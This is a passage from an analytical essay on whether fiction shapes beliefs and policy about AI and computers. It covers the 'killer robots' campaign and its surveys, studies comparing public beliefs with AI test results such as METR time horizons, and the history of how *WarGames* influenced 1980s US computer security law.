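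By this account, the campaign took the name "killer robots" partly in self-defence. "If someone calls you a name you make it your armor," said Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns. Campaigners hoped to mention the films once and then move on to the law of war. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, where delegates from 87 countries spoke, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* from the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons and used it to make the campaign look hysterical.

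The campaigners' early reluctance is hard to explain as self-promotion, because it delayed a cause they later took up. They do have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as sober, and Carpenter is sympathetic to them. She also acknowledges that the name attracted attention, and some campaigners told her that its purpose was always to engage the media.

If the account is right, fiction affected decisions without changing anyone's belief about what robots can do. The organisations held back because of how they expected others to react, much as some prosecutors changed their trials because of their beliefs about jurors and *CSI*. The stories also made a real technology easier to dismiss, which is the effect Vicsek and Pinter worried about.

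### The dispute with Horowitz

The survey, in which most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, mattered to campaigners because it seemed to support a legal argument against them. Human Rights Watch had said that the weapons might fail the test in the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a practice.

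In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published a survey experiment that questioned how firmly the public opposes autonomous weapons. He first asked a version of Carpenter's question and got a similar answer, with 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Other respondents first read a scenario, such as one in which the weapons would protect American troops or would be more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

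Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that such questions lead respondents to the answer, because people who are told to assume that a weapon works and saves soldiers' lives will like it more. She also thought the scenarios were one-sided, because none featured civilian deaths or robots that went out of control. To find out what people believe in good conscience, she thought researchers should ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers in their own words.

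Horowitz replied that his experiment was meant to suggest how opinion might change, rather than to record people's first answers. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so those answers may not last once politicians start to argue about them. He chose favourable scenarios because Carpenter had already found opposition and he wanted to see how firm it was. Not every scenario was favourable, though, since some respondents read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He also pointed out that no question is perfectly neutral. A person who dislikes all weapons will say they oppose autonomous ones, whatever they think of autonomy.

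Carpenter replied that she objected only to the inference about conscience, not to survey experiments themselves. Her argument is stronger here, because someone who would accept a weapon to save soldiers' lives may still think it wrong, and Horowitz's scenarios can't distinguish acceptance from moral approval. But Horowitz is right that majority opposition to these weapons is less firm than a single poll suggests. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a later experiment in several countries, cautions that earlier experiments may have inflated approval, and so understated how firm the opposition is, because they relied almost entirely on Americans and often used "terrorist" targets.

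The contrast between the two surveys is more useful for judging the effect of fiction than the argument about conscience is. Support barely changed when the weapons were given a different name, but it did change when people were asked to assume something different about how well the weapons performed. So a film that changed people's beliefs about how well such weapons work might well change their views on a ban. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different samples, and because accepting a premise to answer a question isn't the same as believing it.

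### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, Bode and colleagues wrote in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers still knew relatively little about whether stories about AI influence public opinion. Several newer experiments address closely related questions but don't test this one directly.

Some experiments use stories but don't measure beliefs about what AI or robots can do. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* uses videos, pictures and short written scenes, and measures attitudes to the robots and a sense of connection with them. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), some participants read a story before documenting the risks of a medical system, then rated how much the story had helped them foresee harm. A story could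 help readers foresee harm and still give them a mistaken idea of how often the system fails.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), like the killer robots survey, tests whether wording matters. Participants answer questions about AI, read texts that describe it in either human or mechanical terms, and answer again. Another group reads a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks to society, which the researchers included to check that one reading session can shift opinion at all. Carpenter's survey had no such check, which makes her null results harder to interpret. But the Doomsday packet consists of articles, not fiction, and the questions concern views on current AI debates.

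*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment that comes closest to measuring beliefs about what AI can do. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or none. The videos, each under five minutes long, presented large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as machines, tools or companions, and were otherwise as alike as the researchers could make them. Participants then rated how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, including remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

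People who watched the companion video credited the models with more of these capacities than the other groups. The machine and tool videos had no such effect. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and found the same pattern, which makes this result much more secure than the one about science fiction fans.

A film such as *Her* presents AI as a companion for two hours instead of five minutes, so it might well have a similar effect. This is still a guess, because the videos were informational and viewers had reason to take them as fact. Green and Brock's experiments suggest that labeling a story as fiction makes little difference, but Rapp and colleagues' experiments suggest that a fantastic setting weakens the effect.

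The ratings also can't all be marked right or wrong. Anyone can check whether a given chatbot could remember an earlier conversation on a given date, but philosophers disagree about whether chatbots have intentions. To detect a distortion, researchers would have to limit themselves to capacities that can be checked.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues also tested behaviour by asking participants to find factual information using a model's answers. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. The video had not changed people's beliefs about the models' mental capacities, so it made them more careful in some other way.

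## What people think AI can do, compared with test results

Researchers can call a belief about AI distorted only if they know what AI could do when they asked about it. What AI can do depends on the month, the task and how often the system has to succeed, and most survey questions don't specify any of the three.

### How quickly the right answer changes

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how well they do computer work using a "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how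 long an agent can work unattended, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November 2026, public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. Someone who knew exactly how hard a software task AI could manage in November 2025, and never checked again, would underestimate it by a factor of about ten a year later, even if films had not influenced them.

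The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

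The required success rate matters at least as much. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, but it reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 2025 survey question about whether AI could do two hours of programming would therefore have had no correct answer.

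METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with full instructions and a computer can usually mark them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". A legislator who hears "27 hours" and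 concludes that AI can take over any three-day job is therefore overestimating AI.

### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

A model that solves very hard problems can still fail at easy ones. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google wrote 136 simple questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They reported the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries a question and its three variants four times each.

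| Model | Single answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 83.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions on every attempt. The drawback for a court or government office is that a user who repeats a question to check the answer will often get the same mistake.

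These scores understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people also got 9% of the questions wrong, even though the final test kept only those whose original version at least three of four people had solved.

People and models also struggled with different things. Among the candidate questions, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest skills, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Yet Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has already helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A person who can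 prove a theorem can usually also count objects in a picture. Assuming the same of AI would lead people to overestimate its visual perception or underestimate its mathematics, depending on which ability they judged it by.

### The public's expectations and the experts'

The best-known comparison of public and expert beliefs about AI is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. The experts had spoken at AI conferences or written papers for them.

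Overall, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. The public was also more likely to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. But the two groups agreed about cashiers, and only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of the experts. The overall gap therefore doesn't clearly show that the public rates AI's abilities more highly than the experts do.

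The 29-point gap on truck drivers is large, and uncertainty explains only part of it. Between 13% and 26% of the public were unsure, depending on the occupation. Even if the figure for truck drivers was 26%, leaving those people out would raise the public's share only to 45%, still 17 points below the experts'. If the experts are right, many Americans underestimated how far AI would replace drivers. But the question covers more than what AI can do. Someone might expect trucks to drive themselves but think trade unions or regulators will protect the jobs. The experts were also forecasting, and those who answered may not represent their field.

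*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), a study of attitudes to traffic surveillance, asked about ability more directly. European and American participants rated AI surveillance as less capable than conventional systems, while Chinese participants saw no significant difference. These ratings fit poorly with the idea that the label "AI" makes people expect exceptional ability, but judging whether they were wrong would require accuracy figures for the systems participants had in mind.

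These surveys covered ordinary adults, so they are a better guide to jurors' beliefs than to legislators'. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a later Pew Research Center survey, found that about half of Americans expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively. The survey is less useful here because that belief is about AI's effect on people rather than what AI can do.

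### A worked example: does AI have experiences?

Conscious machines are common in science fiction, so a survey on AI consciousness is a good place to look for the influence of films. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults chosen to represent the population. The survey described an AI system with subjective experience as one that would perceive and feel things from its own point of view, for example by seeing, hearing or being in pain. One version asked how likely it was that such a system already existed, would exist by 2034, and would exist by 2100. The table gives the median answers, along with the median estimate of the chance that one would never exist.

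| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists (May 2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Exists by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Exists by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Will never exist | 25% | 10% |

The typical American overestimated the likelihood of conscious AI by four percentage points in May 2024, compared with the researchers' answer. The averages were higher, and also about four points apart, at 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, because a minority in each group thought conscious AI quite likely. If half of each group received this version of the question, the margin of error on the gap between the averages is about 3.4 points, so the two groups may have differed very little.

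The gap is also not clearly an error. There is no accepted test for consciousness, and people who build AI systems have no special authority on what it takes to feel pain. If no AI system was conscious in 2024, the typical American's answer was five points too high and the typical researcher's was one point too high.

Either way, the typical American did not believe that the machines in films already existed. This counts against a strong effect of fiction on beliefs about present-day AI, though the comparison would miss any effect common to both groups, because AI researchers watch films too. The minority who thought conscious AI was likely may also have got that idea from sources other than fiction. In 2022, for example, news media widely covered a Google engineer's claim that one of the company's language models had subjective experience.

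In the survey, the public and researchers differed more clearly on what AI would need to do certain jobs. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think it was necessary for any of the abilities on the list. Someone who shares the public's view and believes that today's AI feels nothing has to conclude that it can't write a complex book as well as a person can. Films could encourage this mistake, because characters such as Data and the operating system in *Her* combine great ability with something like an inner life. A viewer might learn to expect the two together and underestimate a system that has only the ability. This explanation is speculative and would need to be tested in an experiment.

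### Overestimates and their likely sources

Besides the belief that AI is conscious, the overestimates that most resemble fiction are that AI has intentions and that it has, or needs, a human body. Chen and colleagues' companion video shows that a portrayal can lead people to attribute more of a mind to chatbots, but an advertisement for a companion app could do the same. The evidence about bodies is weaker, because respondents to Brewer and colleagues' survey who associated AI with "robots" or "computers" may not have imagined a human body.

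Overestimates of AI's reliability are easier to check. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked people in China to rate the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by AI, without saying which was which. Some of those who preferred the AI text praised it for citing relevant studies, but the AI had invented the references. People could make this mistake without being influenced by films, since the citations looked real and the readers apparently didn't check them.

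Cun and colleagues also blame exaggerated marketing for inflated beliefs about AI's reasoning. Companies have a motive to advertise their models' best results, and a score for a single try sounds more impressive than a score for sixteen. But the researchers didn't measure anyone's exposure to marketing, so this claim is no better established than the one about films. Comparisons with fiction have a similar weakness because, as Brewer and colleagues noted, nobody has systematically counted how films portray AI. Without such a count, it is only an impression that errors such as miscounting mugs are rare on screen and that dangerous machines there are more often malicious than careless.

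### Underestimates, including those of experts

The main result of the same experiment suggests that people underestimate AI. Among 49 participants without prior instruction in logic, the AI text scored an average of 3.56 for its argument and the human text 4.20. Among 80 with such instruction, the scores were 3.46 and 3.78, a gap that was not clearly significant. At the end, about nine in ten participants correctly guessed which text came from AI. The researchers conclude that preconceptions about AI lowered its score.

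A simpler explanation is that the AI text was worse. Everyone rated the same pair of texts, and some critics complained that the AI's text lacked examples and reasoning. Randomly labelling the same text as human or AI would have isolated the effect of prejudice. The instruction in logic also hardly changed the AI text's score, and narrowed the gap mainly by making readers harsher on the human author. Some participants did say that AI is weak at logical reasoning. As a general belief, this is now badly out of date, at least for short deduction problems like those Kelly and colleagues used, although an essay needs more than deduction.

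Specialists also underestimate AI. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours can't be compared directly with the original forecast because METR had added harder tasks by then. Even a specialist with access to some of the best data struggles to say how wrong a ten-month-old forecast was, so jurors and legislators can hardly be expected to do better.

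Films probably don't directly cause people to underestimate AI in software, mathematics or research, since fictional machines tend to be brilliant. They might contribute indirectly if people dismiss real results for sounding like science fiction, as Vicsek and Pinter feared. Old information is a more likely cause, because people who rely on it underestimate any technology that improves quickly, whether they got the information from a film, a newspaper or their own experience.

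### Learning from the technology itself

For *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and others did not. Those who talked to the chatbot were less afraid of it, enjoyed it more and had a more critical and realistic view of what it could do. Their views of AI in general barely changed. They became less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and their hopes for what AI might do for society stayed the same.

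A few minutes with a chatbot can change beliefs about what AI can do, and in this case it probably made them more accurate. The experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of experience than Vicsek and Pinter's interviews, because the researchers decided who used the chatbot. But it was only one small study, and it didn't compare using a chatbot with watching a film.

What people learn this way also depends on which model they use and on its settings. On Kelly and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right 45% of the time when it reasoned at length before answering, but 8% when it didn't reason first. Two people using the same product on different settings could therefore draw very different conclusions about AI from accurate observations. Someone who tries only a fast, free or old model may underestimate the best ones. A participant who formed a realistic view of GPT-3.5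 in April 2023 and kept it would now be wrong about nearly everything in METR's tests.

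## WarGames and American computer security law, 1983 to 1987

*WarGames*, an American thriller that opened on 3 June 1983, is the subject of one of the best-documented case histories of a film and government policy. Its teenage hero uses his home computer to dial one telephone number after another in search of a games company, and unknowingly gets into a military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. Officials gave the computer that control because they doubted that human officers would obey an order to launch. The boy starts what he thinks is a game, officers mistake the computer's simulation for a Soviet attack, and the computer then tries to launch the missiles itself.

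According to *WarGames*, an outsider in 1983 could dial into a sensitive military computer, and a machine could start a war by itself. American officials acted on the first claim but did very little about the second.

### Reagan's question

President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June, according to the Reagan Library's list of his screenings. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, arranged the screening. His parents were old friends of the Reagans, and he recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he telephoned the First Lady's office.

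Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, recounts what happened next from Reagan's papers and interviews with participants. On 8 June Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks. He put down his notes, described the film's plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him "the problem is much worse than you think".

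| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposes a federal computer crime law, and President Carter issues a directive on protecting telecommunications |
| September 1982 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on a later version of Ribicoff's bill |
| June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames*, and Vessey answers his question |
| August 1983 | Officials begin to rewrite Carter's directive |
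| September and October 1983 | Another House subcommittee holds three hearings on computer security and shows a clip of the film |
| September 1984 | Reagan signs a new directive, NSDD-145 |
| October 1984 | Congress passes the first federal computer crime law |
| 1986 | Congress expands it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, still the main federal law against hacking |
| 1987 | Congress passes the Computer Security Act, which overrides part of Reagan's directive |

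### Dialling into a military computer

Reagan's question, as Kaplan quotes it, could refer to either of the film's claims. Kaplan interprets it as "Could someone break into our most sensitive computers?", and New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) presents that wording as Reagan's own. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan asked almost the same question as the president when the film ended. As he remembers it, she meant the computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear disaster. The president may have had that in mind too.

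His officials treated it as a question about computer break-ins. Vessey's staff passed it to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems and reasoned that other countries could do the same to America.

The film was broadly right that a military computer could be reached by telephone. While writing it, Lasker and Parkes had worried that the military must keep its computers off the public telephone network. They asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Ware had warned about the security of networked computers in 1967 and had helped design software for the computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks. He told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could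 work from home at weekends.

In the summer of 1983 the "414s", a group of young hackers named after Milwaukee's telephone code, made the news for breaking into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a cancer hospital and other places. At Los Alamos they used a password printed in the manufacturer's manual, which nobody had changed when the laboratory installed the system.

The evidence is weaker for the film's most dramatic detail, a teenager reaching the computer that controls the missiles. A laboratory's computer does not control missiles. Latham and his colleagues accepted that outsiders could get into sensitive systems, but they worried about foreign intelligence agencies, which have far greater resources than a schoolboy. A late draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, the directive that Reagan signed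 as NSDD-145, describes a "hostile intelligence threat" and adds that terrorists and criminals could use the same methods, but it does not mention teenagers with modems.

### A machine that starts a war

The claim about a machine that starts a war was partly right. Warning computers did raise false alarms, and Senators Hart and Goldwater had reported on them in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), three years before the film. But people still decided whether to respond. Lasker recalls that General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told the writers about the false alarms and added, "I sleep well at night knowing that I'm in charge." Hartinger also complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the process to save time. The film therefore exaggerated how much control the military had given computers, but it reflected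 a real argument about whether to give them more.

Vessey's answer, as Kaplan reports it, did not address this risk, and neither did the late draft of the directive. The draft is about keeping information out of the wrong hands and contains nothing on false alarms or on who may order a launch. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, told MEL Magazine that the military put more people "in the loop" after Reagan saw the film, but he offered no evidence.

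*WarGames* matched a fear that Reagan already had. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2018) links his worry about accidental launches to his support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. He announced that plan in March 1983, before the film came out, so *WarGames* can't have inspired it. Weinberg thinks the film reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, but he denies that films changed the president's policy.

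### What legislators said about the film

Members of Congress began to cite *WarGames* within weeks of its release. On 14 July 1983, at a hearing on his bill about computer crime against small businesses, Representative Ron Wyden said that anyone who had seen the film "knows that infiltration of computer systems is no game at all" (House Committee on Small Business, *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act*, 1983). As an example of the harm, he described a company that had to close because a dismissed employee, before leaving, had programmed its computer to cancel every debt customers owed it. This was an inside job unrelated to the film's plot, so Wyden seems to have mentioned *WarGames* mainly to introduce the subject.

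The film played a larger part in the hearings that Representative Dan Glickman's subcommittee began on 26 September. The subcommittee showed a short clip to illustrate how easily an unauthorised user could get into a computer, according to its report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). The first witness, Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, said his group had created an account at Los Alamos and called it "Joshua", after the password in the film. He told a congressman that he first questioned the ethics of what he was doing when the FBI knocked at his door.

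The subcommittee also used the film to explain bad password habits. In one scene the hero gets into his school's computer with a stolen password, and Patrick testified that hackers often didn't need to steal one because so many owners kept the password that came with the system. In the debate on the 1984 law, according to the nostalgia website Throwbacks, congressmen called the film "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing" that a personal computer could do. The film did get this detail right, and the congressmen could say so without believing the rest of the story.

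The subcommittee's members had watched the clip from the film and met a real hacker, but they found that "the greatest threat" still came from people who had permission to use the computers. They also found that the media consistently focused on hackers. The subcommittee recommended stricter vetting and training for federal workers who handled sensitive data, more research, and a national commission to study the subject.

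### Whether the film produced the directive

Kaplan argues that Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies that ended in NSDD-145. The dates fit this account. A routing sheet attached to an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), shows that the officials who prepared the draft first met on 29 August 1983, just under 12 weeks after Reagan spoke to Vessey.

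The same sheet, however, describes the work as a revision of Carter's 1977 directive on telecommunications and does not mention the film or the president's question. Even before Carter's directive, President Ford had ordered the Pentagon and the NSA in September 1976 to plan better protection for telecommunications, according to a historian's post on SIGCIS's *Computer Security History & the US Government* mailing list. The government was already working on the subject and might well have updated its policy without *WarGames*.

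The inclusion of computers was new in 1983 and, according to the routing sheet, "significantly changes the scope" of the policy. This is the change the film is most likely to have influenced, since it was about a computer reached over a telephone line. But there was also a good technical reason to include computers. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the signed directive, explains in its opening that the distinction between telecommunications and computer systems had begun to disappear.

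Settling the matter would require a document from the summer of 1983 that ties the drafting group to Reagan's question. Kaplan's interviews are good evidence that the people involved saw a connection, although they were recalling a story that had become famous. The president's interest probably made the work happen sooner and gave Latham, who became the directive's main author, a better chance of getting it approved.

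### Whether the film produced the computer crime laws

The link between WarGames and the laws is weaker, because Congress had already been considering such laws for years. Ribicoff's 1977 bill failed, partly because critics thought it gave the federal government too much power over crime. Representative Bill Nelson, who had helped pass Florida's 1978 computer crime law, introduced a modified version of Ribicoff's bill.

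Roger Olsen of the Justice Department testified at a hearing on Nelson's bill on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before WarGames opened. He said he could not say a law was "clearly needed", because nobody had good figures on computer crime, but he warned that existing law had gaps. In one case a man stole software by dialling into his former employer's computer, and federal prosecutors could charge him only because two of his 50 calls crossed a state line.

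Olsen also outlined a limited law, according to the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984). Such a law could cover the computers of the federal government and federally insured financial institutions, and punish illegal access as well as fraud and damage. The 1984 law was similar. It made unauthorised access to classified information a felony, and unauthorised access to data held by the government or financial institutions a misdemeanour. The main ideas therefore came from lawyers who were discussing them before *WarGames* was released.

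The Reagan administration also moved slowly, despite the president's interest in the film. The Reagan Library's White House file *Computer Crime* contains testimony that officials prepared for Congress that autumn. The FBI planned to say in October that it had seen "no dramatic increase" in computer crime and had no significant trouble prosecuting it under existing laws, although it supported two of the bills in principle. In November the Justice Department still had no position on whether a new law was desirable, and it asked Congress to leave computer fraud out of a bill on credit cards. This testimony is hard to reconcile with New America's account, in which Vessey's answer to the president led to an anti-hacking law.

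The film more plausibly affected the timing. After years of failed bills, Congress considered at least ten measures on computer crime in 1983 and 1984. *Computer Crime* (1986), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributed the growing interest partly to media reports about hackers. Those reports covered both the film and the 414s, and their effects are difficult to separate. The 414s' break-ins might have prompted a law without *WarGames*, but journalists might have paid less attention to them if the film had not just been a hit.

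In its testimony, the FBI described a group of middle-school children in New York who got into more than 20 computers in the United States and Canada in 1980 and destroyed a Canadian company's inventory and billing records. No federal law followed. This rough comparison suggests that real break-ins by children were not enough by themselves to prompt legislation, and that the film helped. But by 1983 far more families owned computers. Donn Parker, a computer crime researcher, cited an estimate that Americans had about 600,000 computers at home, at least 120,000 of them with modems. Legislators therefore had more reason to worry about young hackers than in 1980, even without the film.

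### Whether the film misdirected policy

Even if *WarGames* was accurate about what hackers could do, critics could argue that it misled lawmakers about what usually went wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the hacker issue was "frequently blown out of proportion" and that dishonest or disgruntled employees were a far greater risk. The largest cases on a list that Parker gave Glickman's subcommittee were frauds and embezzlements, including a $67 million inventory fraud in 1982. The deadliest case on the list was an air crash that killed 257 people after someone negligently programmed a navigation computer.

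A law against hackers could also distract attention from the owners of the computers, since threatening teenagers with prosecution does not make a laboratory change a password that anyone can find in a manual. Patrick testified that common sense would have stopped most of what his group did, and the Office of Technology Assessment agreed that simple safeguards, such as better control of passwords, could have prevented many incidents.

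The evidence that insiders were the greater threat was limited, however. Parker had files on about 1,100 cases, but he told the subcommittee that most had come to light by accident and that he wondered how many clever criminals nobody caught. Companies may also catch dishonest employees more easily than strangers on a telephone line, in which case the known cases would understate the number of outsiders.

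Ware told the subcommittee that insiders were the main problem for businesses, but that the Defense Department also had to protect its computers against the full technical resources of major foreign powers. *WarGames* is about a military computer, so figures on bank fraud don't show that it was wrong to worry about intruders in military systems. The Office of Technology Assessment expected outside attacks to become more serious as telecommunications linked more computers.

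The text of the 1984 law partly supports the charge that WarGames misdirected lawmakers. Representative William Hughes, its sponsor, built it around trespass, or unauthorised access to particular kinds of information, and paid less attention to the use of computers for fraud. He did include sections on fraud and on losses of $5,000 or more, but they were dropped in negotiations with the Senate. The old dispute about federal power seems to explain their removal better than the film's influence does. The law also covered some insiders, because it applied to people who had permission to use a computer but used it for purposes beyond that permission.

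The film probably drew more attention to young hackers in 1983 and 1984 than they warranted. There is much less evidence that it made the resulting laws worse, because Glickman's subcommittee recognised the problem of insiders and most of the legal ideas predated the film.

### A film as a reason to ask an expert

Of the four steps from a story to a decision, exposure is certain here, and the film very probably changed what Reagan believed about the security of military computers. His new belief was closer to the facts than his old one because he asked someone who could find out, so the film did not distort his view on this point. People have since raised similar questions about Joe Biden and *Mission: Impossible*, and in any such case it matters a great deal whether the viewer checked the story with an expert.

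Ware had explained the problem in 1967, but Kaplan writes that his concerns first entered high-level policymaking through the screening that prompted Reagan's question. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames effect". He told MEL Magazine that scientists often advise on films because they hope to frighten the public into supporting a cause. If so, the accuracy of *WarGames* owed a good deal to the screenwriters' choice of adviser, and a film with a worse adviser could frighten people about a false threat.

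The film and Latham's answer cannot be counted as independent evidence. Ware and Latham were old friends, and Ware had served on the NSA's scientific advisory board, so they had probably influenced each other's views. Latham also knew about the NSA's own hacking, which gave him separate grounds for his answer. But he had an interest in the answer too, because the directive he went on to write gave his former agency much more power. It made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers, and in the late draft the civilian National Bureau of Standards could issue only the computer security standards that the NSA approved.

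Kaplan describes the directive as putting the NSA in charge of all the nation's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens. The late draft is milder and says only that the government should encourage and help companies to protect sensitive systems. The directive still alarmed Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, who did not want an agency set up to spy on foreigners to have any such role at home. The alarm grew after October 1986, when the committees that ran the new system issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986).

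Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for standards on unclassified federal computers and required agencies to write security plans and train their staff. GAO, Congress's audit office, had testified in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that Reagan's directive already served much of the bill's purpose. The dispute was mainly about which agency should be in charge. *WarGames* had not raised that question, and an expert on hacking could not have settled it for the president.

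## The European Parliament's robotics resolution of 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission, which proposes European Union laws, to draft rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. The vote was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017). The resolution's text mentions Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, whereas members of Congress mentioned *WarGames* in speeches and hearings. Critics argued that the resolution's most controversial idea also came from science fiction. The Commission did not have to follow the recommendations, so the resolution by itself did not change anyone's legal rights.

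### Where the fiction appears

The European Parliament's adopted text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with lettered recitals that give reasons, followed by numbered paragraphs that make requests. Its only references to fiction are in two recitals and a footnote.

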